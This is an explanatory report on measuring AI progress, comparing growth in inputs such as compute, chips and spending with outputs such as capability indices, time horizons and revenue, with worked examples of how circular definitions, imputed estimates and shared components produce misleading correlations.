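# Comparing trends in AI inputs with trends in AI outputs, and avoiding circular measures

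## What it means to compare AI inputs with AI outputs

Inputs to artificial intelligence (AI) are the resources developers use to make and run their systems, such as money, chips, computation, data and researchers' time. Outputs are what those resources produce, such as a model's ability to do tasks, the useful work people get from it and the economic value of that work. Forecasters often compare the growth of an input with the growth of an output to infer how one drives the other. This inference requires the two to be measured separately. If one is defined by, estimated from or partly made up of the other, the comparison is a circular measure, and the two will move together regardless of what happens in AI.

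### From money to revenue and back

Money buys chips, and running those chips over time produces computation, or compute, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Developers use part of that compute to train a model. The trained model has certain capabilities, customers pay to use it, and the revenue goes towards the next round of chips. OpenAI's finance chief described her company as this kind of loop in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026), writing that compute leads to stronger models, stronger models to wider adoption, adoption to revenue, and revenue to more compute.

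An analyst can study the link between any two points on the chain, and most items can be either an input or an output depending on the link. Training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, is an output if the analyst is asking what a billion dollars buys and an input if the analyst is asking what makes models capable. Capability is likewise an output of training and an input to revenue.

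Growth rates also differ from point to point. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps public data on AI, reports in *Data Insights* that agentic inference capacity (how much work the available chips can do when they run AI agents) grew 4.6× in a year, while compute capacity grew 2.6×. Two people could both report "the growth of compute" and give figures that differ by nearly a factor of two.

### The arithmetic of growth

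A growth factor is the number a quantity multiplies by in a year. If the factor is g, the doubling time in months is 12 × log 2 ÷ log g, and the growth in orders of magnitude (OOMs, factors of ten) per year is the base-10 logarithm of g. The November 2026 update of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives all three measures for several inputs. The conversions for training cost in the last row are this report's own calculations.

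| Quantity | Factor per year | Doubling time | OOMs per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train frontier language models | 5× | 5.2 months | 0.70 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | 9 months | 0.40 |
| AI chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 1.7 years | 0.17 |
| Cost of training | 3.5× | 6.6 months | 0.54 |

Logarithms help because they turn multiplication into addition. The compute a developer can buy equals dollars spent times compute per dollar, so the OOMs of the last two rows should add up to the OOMs of the first. They roughly do, since 0.54 and 0.17 add up to 0.71, or about 5× a year (own calculation). This is only a loose check that the figures are consistent, because the rows cover different periods. It isn't evidence about AI, because the three quantities are related by definition.

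Some output measures have no natural zero, so a percentage growth rate for them would mean little. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), for example, gives each model a single score, fitted statistically to results on many benchmarks. Its frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Progress on such a measure is better expressed in points per order of magnitude (OOM) of input.

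When the input and the output both grow multiplicatively, the usual summary is the elasticity, the percentage change in the output that goes with a one per cent change in the input. Between two dates, it equals the logarithm of the output's growth factor divided by the logarithm of the input's. A tenfold increase in the input goes with a tenfold increase in the output if the elasticity is 1, but only about a 3.2-fold increase if it is 0.5.

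Friar's figures for OpenAI give a small example. The company had 0.2 gigawatts of compute in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. Its annualised revenue over the same years was $2 billion, $6 billion and a little over $20 billion. Compute grew 9.5× and revenue about 10×, so the elasticity is log 10 ÷ log 9.5, or 1.02 (own calculation). The data are too imprecise to support the second decimal. If the 0.2 gigawatts was rounded from anything between 0.15 and 0.25, the elasticity could be anywhere from 0.91 to 1.14. Gigawatts also measure electrical power, which is only a proxy for operations.

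Still, the two series rose together, and Friar concludes from this that more compute would have brought faster adoption and more revenue. That may be right, because if customers want more than the chips can serve, extra capacity should sell. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports an estimate that the supply of tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, is growing 3–4× a year while demand grows at about 10×. But the shortage needs its own evidence like this, because an elasticity calculated from two endpoints only describes what happened and can't show what more compute would have done.

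### Growth, share and the effect of a slowdown

People who compare inputs with outputs tend to conflate three questions: how fast each grows, what share of the output's growth the input accounts for, and what would happen to the output if the input grew more slowly.

Comparing growth rates requires only one good data series for inputs and one for outputs, but the rates alone don't show what share of the output growth came from a particular input. For example, dividing 14 ECI points a year by 0.7 OOMs of training compute a year gives 20 points per OOM (own calculation). Dividing this way attributes the whole gain to compute, although developers also found better methods and data over the same period.

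To calculate an input's share, an analyst needs an elasticity estimated with those other things held fixed. The input's contribution is the elasticity times the input's growth in OOMs, and its share is that contribution divided by the output's growth. Suppose an output grows by 1 OOM a year, compute grows by 0.7, and the elasticity is 0.5. Compute contributes 0.35 OOMs, or 35 per cent. The other 65 per cent is the residual, the part the measured inputs don't account for.

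Real estimates of this split are much less certain than the growth rates used to calculate them. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* combined a capability trend with data on training compute and found that developers need around six times less compute each year to reach the same capability. When Epoch AI gathered such estimates for a newsletter essay on software progress, their error bars ran from about 1.1× to 300× a year.

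Knowing compute's exact share of past output growth is not enough to predict the effect of a compute slowdown. In the same toy case, suppose the growth of compute halves, from 0.7 to 0.35 OOMs a year. If better methods arrive regardless, output still grows by 0.825 OOMs a year, or 6.7×. If better methods come from experiments that themselves need compute, and slow down in proportion, output grows by 0.5 OOMs a year, or 3.2×. Compute's share of past growth is 35 per cent in both cases (own calculation).

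The second world is plausible. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth of model capabilities. Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. These claims are compatible because the first is about algorithmic progress's share of recent capability growth, while the second is about what research depends on.

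In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) built the dependence of AI outputs on inputs into a forecast. Their output is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. In their model, investment in compute also leads to better algorithms, so a compute slowdown slows growth in the time horizon both directly and by slowing algorithmic progress. The model also assumes that software cannot improve itself in a runaway process without more compute. If such a runaway is likely, a compute slowdown should matter less than the model implies.

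Policy proposals usually depend on how much slowing an input would delay AI progress, and the answer depends heavily on which input slows and for whom. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap on the share of compute going to capabilities research, starting in January 2027, would delay an "intelligence explosion" (AI rapidly improving AI) by a year. Anthropic's decision to put off the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks was a far smaller intervention. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the modelled delay to dangerous capabilities was only two to three days at the median. Both figures come from forecasters' models, and nobody has observed either delay, but they do estimate the effect of a slowdown, which a growth rate or a share can't.

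### Three ways to measure something against itself

The simplest circularity is circularity by definition, where the analyst computes one side of the comparison from the other. Suppose a company spends $100 million on chips one year and $300 million the next, and an analyst who can't observe what the chips produced values the output at cost. Measured output triples along with spending, so the elasticity is exactly 1, and it would be 1 even if the company never used the chips. Plotting effective compute against physical training compute carries the same risk, because effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by an efficiency gain.

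A comparison between two inputs can also be circular. Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025) reports that since 2010 training datasets have doubled every nine to ten months, the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) about every year, and training compute about every six months. The three rise together partly for an empirical reason, since bigger models need more data. But a standard way to estimate a language model's training compute, set out in Epoch AI's *Estimation*, is 6 × parameters × training examples × passes over the data. If the number of passes is fixed, growth in data and parameters at those rates means that estimated compute must double about every 5.3 months (own calculation), so the match with the reported six months is not an empirical finding.

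Circularity by estimation occurs when an analyst uses data on outputs to estimate missing data on inputs, or the reverse. For example, many developers don't disclose how much compute they used to train their models. For some of these models, Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores, using curves of score against compute fitted to models whose compute it knows.

For example, suppose three models have known training compute of 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP and scores of 50, 60 and 70. The line through them rises ten points per OOM. A fourth model scores 65, but its developer publishes nothing, so an analyst uses the line to estimate its compute at 10^25.5 FLOP. If the developer had unusually good methods and actually used only 10^24.5 FLOP, the model's score is ten points above what the line predicts for that compute. The estimate instead places the model exactly on the line,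 which hides the evidence of better methods and makes the link between compute and capability look tighter than it is.

Epoch AI tells users to exclude compute estimates based on benchmark scores from any analysis of benchmarks against compute. Its database records the estimation method, so these estimates are easy to filter out. They can still be used for other questions. For a comparison of training compute inside and outside China, Epoch AI imputed values for 11 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from their benchmark scores. This wasn't circular because the comparison looked at how compute grew over time, and adding the estimates barely changed the result. Using the same 11 values in a chart of compute against capability would be circular.

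The remaining kind of circularity comes from a shared component, where the input and output measures both contain the same third quantity. The statistician Karl Pearson called the result "spurious correlation". Suppose benchmark score, training compute and cost vary independently across a set of models, all with the same relative spread. If an analyst plots score per dollar against compute per dollar, the correlation will be about 0.5, because both are divided by cost. *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* derives the correlation for this kind of case.

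We can see why by taking logarithms, which turns the two ratios into log score minus log cost and log compute minus log cost. If the three logarithms are independent and each has variance s², each difference has variance 2s². The differences share the s² that comes from cost, so their correlation is s² ÷ 2s² = 0.5. The correlation is higher when cost varies more than the other two quantities. If the logarithm of cost has three times the standard deviation of the others, the correlation is 9 ÷ 10 = 0.9 (own calculation). AI data often look like this because training runs differ in size by several orders of magnitude.

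Division is only one way that two measures can come to share a component. *When is a correlation between non-independent variables "spurious"?* (2004) simulated four kinds of overlap, including two products with a common factor, a quantity against a ratio that contains it, and a part against the whole. The last kind applies to AI investment, which is part of the gross domestic product it is supposed to raise. Epoch AI's database has an example of a common factor. Hardware-based estimates of training compute multiply the number of chips by their speed, running time and utilisation, and estimates of power draw multiply the number of chips by the power each one needs. An error that doubles the chip count doubles both estimates and moves the model along the trend.

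Kronmal (1993), in *Spurious Correlation and the Fallacy of the Ratio Standard Revisited*, complained that researchers had largely ignored decades of warnings about ratios. But ratios aren't always wrong. According to *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, the choice between a ratio and the raw quantities depends on which of them the causes under study directly determine. For instance, customers respond to the price per token, so a study of demand can reasonably use that ratio.

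### Feedback is not a measurement fault

Revenue pays for compute, and compute helps to earn revenue. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) describes this as a feedback loop and puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. As in a circular measure, each side depends on the other, but the dependence here is between actual revenue and actual compute, not just between their estimates. If every developer published exact meter readings and audited accounts, a correlation due purely to circular measurement would disappear, but the feedback would remain.

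Unlike an identity, feedback can also weaken or break. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) collects press reports that OpenAI ended November 2026 with annualised revenue of roughly $50 billion, about the same as two months earlier, and expected to burn $45 billion of cash over the year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* cites testimony by OpenAI's president that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure. Investors cover the gap between revenue and spending, so compute can grow faster than revenue for as long as they are willing to fund it.

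A simple regression of revenue on compute gives the wrong answer even with perfect data, because each affects the other. Suppose one per cent more compute raises revenue by 0.5 per cent, and one per cent more revenue raises compute by 0.8 per cent, with independent random shocks of equal size to each. Regressing the logarithm of revenue on the logarithm of compute then gives a slope of 0.79 instead of 0.5. If compute had no effect on revenue, the slope would still be 0.49 (own calculation). When a product becomes popular for reasons unrelated to compute, the extra revenue buys more chips, and the regression slope includes that revenue as if the chips had produced it.

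Checking whether compute or revenue rose first doesn't easily show which caused the other. Friar writes that OpenAI has to commit to compute years in advance, and that capacity sometimes leads usage and sometimes follows it. A company that orders chips because it expects revenue will have the chips before the revenue. To isolate the effect of compute, an analyst needs a change in compute that neither revenue nor expected revenue caused, such as a data centre opening late because of a storm.

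## Choosing and measuring the input

Most comparisons of AI inputs with outputs use one of five inputs: dollars, chips, training compute, research and development (R&D) compute, or researchers. These inputs grow at different rates and suit different questions, so an analyst should choose one before looking at any trend.

### Which input suits which question

The growth rates below are all from Epoch AI. Those for training cost, quarterly chip sales and training compute come from its trends dashboard, as updated on 5 November 2026. The two developers' spending rates come from its data insight of 18 November, and the rate for all available chips comes from its chip data.

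| Input | A question it suits | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of training | How big a budget will the next model need? | 3.5× | Current trend, November 2026 |
| One developer's spending on compute | How long can investors pay for this growth? | 4× (Anthropic), 3× (OpenAI) | Current trend, November 2026 |
| Computing power of chips sold each quarter | How fast is the industry adding capacity? | 2.5× | Since 2024 |
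| Computing power of all available chips | How much AI can the world run? | 3.3× | Since 2022 |
| Training compute of frontier language models | Why is one model more capable than another? | 5× | Since 2020 |

Dollars are a good measure of input for questions about budgets, because investors decide how much to spend and only indirectly determine how many operations the money buys. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

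AI chips are a good input measure for questions about the whole industry, but a plain count ignores differences in their computing power. Broadcom, which produces Google's AI chips, shipped about 65 per cent more of them in its third fiscal quarter of 2026 than in its second, but their total computing power doubled. Analysts therefore usually convert to H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power. They also have to separate new sales from the total stock. Sales grew about 6× in 2023 before slowing to 2.5× a year, and if they continue at that pace, the stock's growth will also slow towards 2.5× a year. Not all the chips go to the developers whose models top the rankings. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's share of the world's working AI compute at 10 to 15 per cent at the end of 2025, and lower a year earlier, so OpenAI's compute was growing faster than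 the world's.

Training compute is the natural input for comparing one model with another, but it is a poor measure of research effort because it leaves out the failed runs and small experiments that led to the model. R&D compute includes them, so it suits questions about how fast methods improve, but it is harder to observe. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes estimates of the total computing power that each of five developers uses for R&D and inference (running finished models). To calculate R&D compute from these totals, an analyst needs the R&D share in each year. If a developer's total triples while the R&D share falls from 60 to 40 per cent, its R&D compute only doubles (own calculation).

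The number of researchers is a suitable input measure for studying whether new ideas are getting harder to find. It worked better when people did nearly all the research. Now AI labour must be counted as an input too, and deciding how to do so is a separate problem.

### Estimating training compute

Developers seldom publish how much compute they used, so most figures for recent models are estimates. Epoch AI uses two main methods to make these estimates, and prefers to count operations when it knows enough about the model and its data.

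The forward pass, in which the model makes a prediction, takes about two operations per parameter per token, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many. The total, about six operations per parameter per token, is the 6 in the standard formula. For a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters on any given token, the analyst counts only the active ones.

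Epoch AI calculates the training compute for the model in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer design behind today's language models. Adding up the layers gives 3.1 × 10^8 FLOP per token for a forward pass. Multiplying by 3 to include the backward pass, then by 300,000 steps of 25,000 tokens each, gives a total of 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP. The short formula, with 210 million parameters, gives 9.5 × 10^18 (own calculation). This is about a third too high because about 60 million of the parameters are in lookup tables, which need almost no arithmetic.

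The second method starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × running time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of the chips' peak speed that the training run achieves. It is typically 30 to 50 per cent in large runs, because chips sit idle while data arrives from memory or from other chips. For ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, OpenAI disclosed that training took roughly 2,500 V100-days, equivalent to one Nvidia V100 chip running for 2,500 days. A V100 performs up to 1.25 × 10^14 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and a day has 86,400 seconds. At 30 per cent utilisation, the estimate is 2,500 × 86,400 × 1.25 × 10^14 × 0.3, or 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

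The utilisation rate and the 16-bit format are assumptions, because OpenAI's announcement specified neither. With 50 per cent utilisation, the estimate would be 1.35 × 10^22 FLOP. When utilisation is the only guess, Epoch AI rates an estimate "confident", with a 90 per cent interval of a factor of 3 either way. For ImageGPT, that interval would be 2.7 × 10^21 to 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP (own calculation). More ambiguous estimates are rated "likely", with a factor of 10 either way, or "speculative", with a factor of 31. The GPT-4 estimate is rated "speculative" because it relies on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of the training run.

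In a chart of training compute over time, random errors of this size scatter the points around the trend but don't bias its slope. In a regression of capability on compute, they flatten the slope, because part of the apparent variation in compute is noise that has no effect on capability. Suppose the true compute of a set of models has a standard deviation of one OOM, and the errors are independent of it. "Confident" estimates would then shrink the slope to 92 per cent of its true value, "likely" ones to 73 per cent and "speculative" ones to 55 per cent (own calculation). An analyst who combines old, well-documented models with recent ones whose developers disclose little could easily mistake the flatter slope among the recent models for a sign that compute has started to matter less.

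An analyst also has to decide what to include in the total. In a 2025 essay with writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, Epoch AI says it adds compute for pre-training (learning to predict text) and post-training (refining the model afterwards) without weighting them, and leaves out supporting work such as generating synthetic data. For Microsoft's phi-4 model, generating such data took about a quarter of the compute used for pre-training. Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one, poses a similar problem if the total includes only the small model's training run. If counted compute grows 5× while uncounted compute rises from 10 to 50 per cent of the counted amount, the true input grows 6.8× (own calculation), and the analyst will attribute the uncounted growth to better methods.

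Even the operations that are counted aren't interchangeable. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI's o1 took less than 10 per cent more compute to train than GPT-4o, yet o1 scored 77 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, compared with GPT-4o's 48 per cent. Part of that gain came from letting o1 think for longer when answering, which training compute doesn't include.

### Compute inferred from benchmark scores

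Epoch AI estimates some of the compute values in its database from fitted curves of benchmark score against compute. It checks that these values stay reasonable when it leaves out some benchmark results, but this only tests whether different benchmarks give consistent estimates.

To estimate the compute used for leading language models from 2024, Epoch AI restricted its fit to models about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family, or more efficient. That is sensible for estimating compute, but the estimates then depend on an assumption about how good the developer's methods were, which is one of the things a regression of capability on compute is meant to help determine.

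Leaving these values in also makes the regression look more precise than it is. Suppose an analyst has 20 models with independently known compute and fits a straight line of score on the logarithm of compute. The analyst then adds 20 more models, using the same line to infer their compute from their scores. These models add no new information about compute, but they all fall exactly on the line, so the slope and the total squared error stay the same while the number of observations doubles. If the new models are spread out like the old ones, the standard error of the slope falls by about half (own calculation).

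Epoch AI advises dropping these values before running the regression. The models that remain come disproportionately from developers who publish details, so the slope may not hold for the others. A narrower sample is still better than a wider one in which half the points fit the line by construction.

Filtering the database won't catch every circular measure. For example, an outsider might estimate a model's compute by guessing its size from the price its developer charges. That estimate shouldn't be compared with revenue, because it already depends on a commercial output.

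### Turning dollars into FLOP

To convert a budget into operations, an analyst can multiply the dollars by chip performance per dollar, which has grown 49 per cent a year since 2023. The result then depends on how that price series was built. Epoch AI uses one representative purchase price for each type of chip, and its series covers chips sold up to the end of 2025. But Epoch AI's introduction to its estimates of developers' compute notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent most of it from cloud companies, and rental prices may not follow purchase prices.

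Anthropic's spending grew from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of about $40 billion by the third quarter of 2026, a factor of roughly 90. If a dollar bought the same amount of compute throughout, Anthropic's compute also grew 90-fold. If each dollar bought 49 per cent more every year for three years, compute grew about 300-fold (own calculation). The spending data can't show which is closer to the truth, so the estimate of compute growth can differ by more than a factor of three depending on the assumed change in prices.

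A smooth price trend can also assign growth to the wrong years. Performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips came to account for most new spending. An analyst who applied growth of 49 per cent a year from early 2023 would estimate that a dollar bought 1.8 times as much compute by mid-2024 (own calculation), when the amount had hardly changed. Any capability gains in those 18 months would then seem to have needed far more compute than they did.

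Epoch AI's price series and its training compute estimates also use different units. The price series measures performance as peak operations per second times the bits in each number, so one 16-bit operation counts the same as two 8-bit ones. The compute estimates count operations regardless of format. A developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic can roughly double its FLOP on the same chips, but converting its spending to compute with the price series would miss the increase.

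The reverse mistake is to multiply growth in training compute by growth in hardware performance or spending, which it already includes. Training compute grows 5× a year because developers run more chips at once, run them for longer and use better chips. If an analyst multiplies that 5× by the 1.49× improvement in chips and reports 7.5×, the better chips are counted twice. Multiplying by the 3.5× growth in training cost as well gives 26× a year (own calculation). In OOMs, the total almost exactly doubles, from 0.70 to 1.41, because growth in cost times growth in performance per dollar is roughly the growth in compute. An analyst can use the 5× total or break it down into those two parts.

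### Quality-adjusted inputs

A plain FLOP count can understate how much better chips have become at a particular job. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li reports that agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6×. The difference, a factor of about 1.8, is an adjustment for what the FLOP count misses.

The 4.6× figure comes from an Inference Performance Index, which covers memory and communication between chips as well as operations per second (Li, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, 2026). Memory matters because a chip running a large model often spends more time fetching numbers than multiplying them. Epoch AI reports that total memory bandwidth (the rate at which chips can fetch data) is growing 4.1× a year for AI chips shipped since 2022. That is much closer to 4.6× than to 2.6×, which suggests that faster memory explains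 much of the gap, although the figures cover different periods.

Memory and communication are properties of the hardware, so adjusting for them doesn't move gains in model capability into the input. But the adjustment lowers the elasticity of an output growing tenfold a year from 2.4 against the plain measure to 1.5 against the adjusted one (own calculation). The adjusted measure suits questions about how much work the world's chips can serve. Its weights are wrong for training because they describe inference.

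An adjustment becomes circular when it depends on what the models can do. One test is to imagine that developers release a better model while the chips stay the same. If the measured input rises, it includes some output. Epoch AI's estimate of whether a compute shortage was coming passes this test, because it assumed that all the chips were serving one model, Kimi K2.6. Replacing that model every year with the newest efficient one would fail, because better software would then be counted as more hardware.

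Suppose agentic capacity grows 4.6× and new models also complete the same tasks with a third as many tokens. An analyst who measures the input as "tasks the chips could complete" gets growth of 13.8×. If the chips are fully busy in both years, the output, tasks completed, also grows 13.8×. The elasticity is then 1, and would be 1 however the models had changed. Using the 4.6× growth in hardware capacity as the input instead gives an elasticity of 1.7 (own calculation), and the excess over 1 reflects the better models. Weighting compute by revenue or benchmark scores creates the same problem.

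### What developers disclosed in 2026

Anthropic has published some figures on how it divides its R&D compute. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public track compute allocation, AI's share of AI research, and the oversight of AI agents. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, safety work took about 6 per cent of Anthropic's R&D compute in the week of 13–20 July 2026, and research driven by AI took about 12 per cent.

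These shares cover a single week, so they can't yield a growth rate. If Anthropic published the same shares every quarter along with the total, an analyst could build the series needed for comparisons with research progress. With safety work's share at 6 per cent, removing it from R&D compute would barely change the level, and would affect the growth rate only if the share changed a great deal.

The disclosure about training compute matters more for existing trends. In the same essay that compares pretraining loss with capability, Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have typically been too high. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, as *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) also reports. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong discussion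 thread, adds that this figure includes post-training, so the estimates don't look too high merely because Anthropic counted only pretraining.

According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish used this number to argue that a regulatory threshold of 10^26 FLOP would miss capable models, and that 10^25 would be better. He expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, which makes it harder to dismiss the figure as self-serving.

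In the LessWrong thread, the commenter Vladimir Nesov used the news to revise his estimate for the Claude Opus 4 series, which shows how an outsider can overestimate compute. He had assumed about 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per parameter, but now thinks 450 billion and 60 are more likely. With the standard formula, this lowers the estimate from 3.0 × 10^26 to 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP (own calculation). The number of tokens is itself a multiple of the parameters, so an error in the parameter count enters the formula twice. Nesov also based his size estimate partly on the profit margin Anthropic would make from serving the model, and commercial evidence of this kind would make a comparison with revenue circular. He points out that a statement about "most" Claude models does not rule out that the largest ones exceeded 10^26 FLOP.

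Overestimating an input by a constant factor doesn't affect growth rates or elasticities. If every estimate is four times too high, the whole line on a logarithmic chart moves up by 0.6 OOMs and its slope stays the same. An overestimate that changes over time does affect them, because measured growth equals true growth times the growth of the error. Suppose outside estimates of a developer's training compute were accurate three years ago but are four times too high today. If compute appears to have grown 5× a year, it really grew 3.1× a year. If capability rose 14 ECI points a year, the gain per OOM of compute was 28 points, compared with the 20 an analyst would calculate from the inflated series (own calculation). The larger gain could mean that compute contributed more per OOM than it seemed, or that better methods contributed more alongside it.

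There may be some drift, because developers used to publish more, and estimates for recent models rely on more guesswork. Guesswork also biases a trend drawn through the models with the highest compute estimates, since a model can make that list because its compute was overestimated. If 20 models all used the same amount of compute, the five highest estimates would be about 2.2 times too high on average with errors of the "confident" size, and 5.5 times too high with errors of the "likely" size (own calculation). Real models differ in compute, so the effect would be smaller, but it would still grow as developers disclosed less.

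However, some overestimates date from before 2026. In March 2025, Willison (2025) relayed a correction from Anthropic that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. One earlier case can't establish that the error was constant, and Kaplan's statement doesn't include its size for any year. It is therefore safest to re-estimate old and new models with the same assumptions. Dividing the 2026 estimates by four but leaving the 2024 estimates unchanged would reduce estimated growth from 5× to 2.5× a year (own calculation). If the 2024 estimates were also four times too high, the uneven correction would account for all of that apparent slowdown.

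## Choosing an output that is measured separately from the input

An output measure is safe to compare with an input if an analyst can calculate it without knowing the model's compute, cost or release date. If the calculation requires any of those facts, the measure already contains part of what the analyst wants to explain.

An output should be measured without using the input it will be compared with. The share of exam questions a model answers correctly meets this requirement. Three measures that don't are the same score divided by the cost of training, effective compute, which is calculated starting from physical compute, and "points above the trend for its year", which requires the release date.

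A model's rank among all the models released so far fails less obviously, because it partly depends on how often developers release models. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, imagines a developer that already has a much better model than anyone else. Releasing that model at once raises the top rank by one, but if the developer first releases a hundred small steps towards it, the same model ends up a hundred places higher.

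### From one benchmark to a capability index

Any single benchmark passes the test, but models often reach the top of one within months or a few years, so it can't supply a long series. The ECI combines many benchmarks to get around this. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, Epoch AI describes the statistical model behind it:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope, which is steeper when its tasks are closer in difficulty. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x), turns the result into a score between 0 and 100 per cent.

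A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. If the slope is 1 and capability rises in one-unit steps from two units below the difficulty to two units above it, the scores are 12, 27, 50, 73 and 88 per cent (own calculation). Progress on the benchmark seems to speed up and then slow down, although capability rises steadily.

Epoch AI fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced those scores. The models don't all need scores on the same benchmarks. If GPT-4 and o1 share one benchmark, and o1 and GPT-5 share another, the fit can compare GPT-4 with GPT-5 through o1.

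The ECI passes the independence test because its formula includes neither time nor compute. Epoch AI found that the capability of the best models had risen roughly linearly, by about 0.55 units a year, and nothing in the method forced that result.

The scores don't determine where zero is or how large a unit is. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. The published index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, a choice that Epoch AI calls arbitrary. Percentage gains in the ECI therefore mean little.

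In November 2026, Epoch AI changed its method for fitting the ECI. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) gives two benefits: better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparisons between models. Direct comparisons help because separate error ranges can mislead. In Epoch AI's frontier data, for example, o1 scores 142.7 (90 per cent interval 140.9 to 143.7) and Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 144.6 (142.6 to 147.3). The intervals overlap, but an error in the estimated difficulty of a benchmark that both models took would move both scores together. A Bayesian fit estimates all the capabilities jointly, so it can give the probability that one model is ahead of the other.

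The new version has a weakness near the top of the scale, where its results depend on how the analyst treats perfect scores (Tim H, 2026, *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*). On a logistic curve, only infinite capability gives a score of exactly 100 per cent, so the analyst has to replace a perfect score with a slightly lower one. With a slope of 1, a score of 99 per cent puts a model 4.6 units above the benchmark's difficulty, and 99.9 per cent puts it 6.9 units above (own calculation). An analyst who finds a jump among the newest models should check that it doesn't depend on this choice.

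A single index also hides differences between skills. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software engineering alone, Astra scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167. A study of how compute affects AI's usefulness to programmers would rank the two models differently depending on which index it used.

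### Time horizon and pretraining loss

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, calculates time horizons by timing people on a set of tasks and giving the same tasks to models. It then fits almost the same curve as the ECI:

probability of success = σ(α × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task and h is the model's time horizon. When t equals h, the model has a 50 per cent chance of success. The calculation uses people's working times and the model's results, so it passes the independence test. But the tasks are mostly tidy problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a model that can do an eight-hour task of that kind can't necessarily do a day of someone's job. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder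 to measure.

Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model, one that has had only the first stage of training, predicts text it hasn't seen. The evaluator takes the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token, then averages the results. A lower loss means better predictions. This output is also measured separately from the input, since someone with the base model and some text could calculate it without knowing how the developer trained the model. In practice, the person calculating it usually works for the developer, because the leading companies don't release their base models.

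More training compute usually lowers the loss, but that is an empirical finding about training rather than something true by definition. A badly designed training run could use as much compute as a well-designed one and end with a higher loss.

### The problem of equal steps

All four measures can rank models. Claims that progress is exponential, or that compute has diminishing returns, also require a scale on which each step represents the same amount of capability. The Celsius scale has this property for temperature, since the step from 10 to 20 degrees is the same size as the step from 20 to 30. Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability is known to have this property.

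His clearest example is the time horizon. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 per cent time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719, an increase of 426 minutes. If every minute represented the same amount of capability, that update would have added more capability than the whole history of AI up to Opus 4.5.

Lewis considers whether this is an unfair case, since Opus 4.6 was somewhat above the trend and error ranges are very wide for the longest horizons. At 80 per cent success instead of 50, the update was only about 40 per cent as large as everything before it. But he finds the same implausible result for the step from Opus 4.1 to 4.5, at both success rates and with narrower error ranges.

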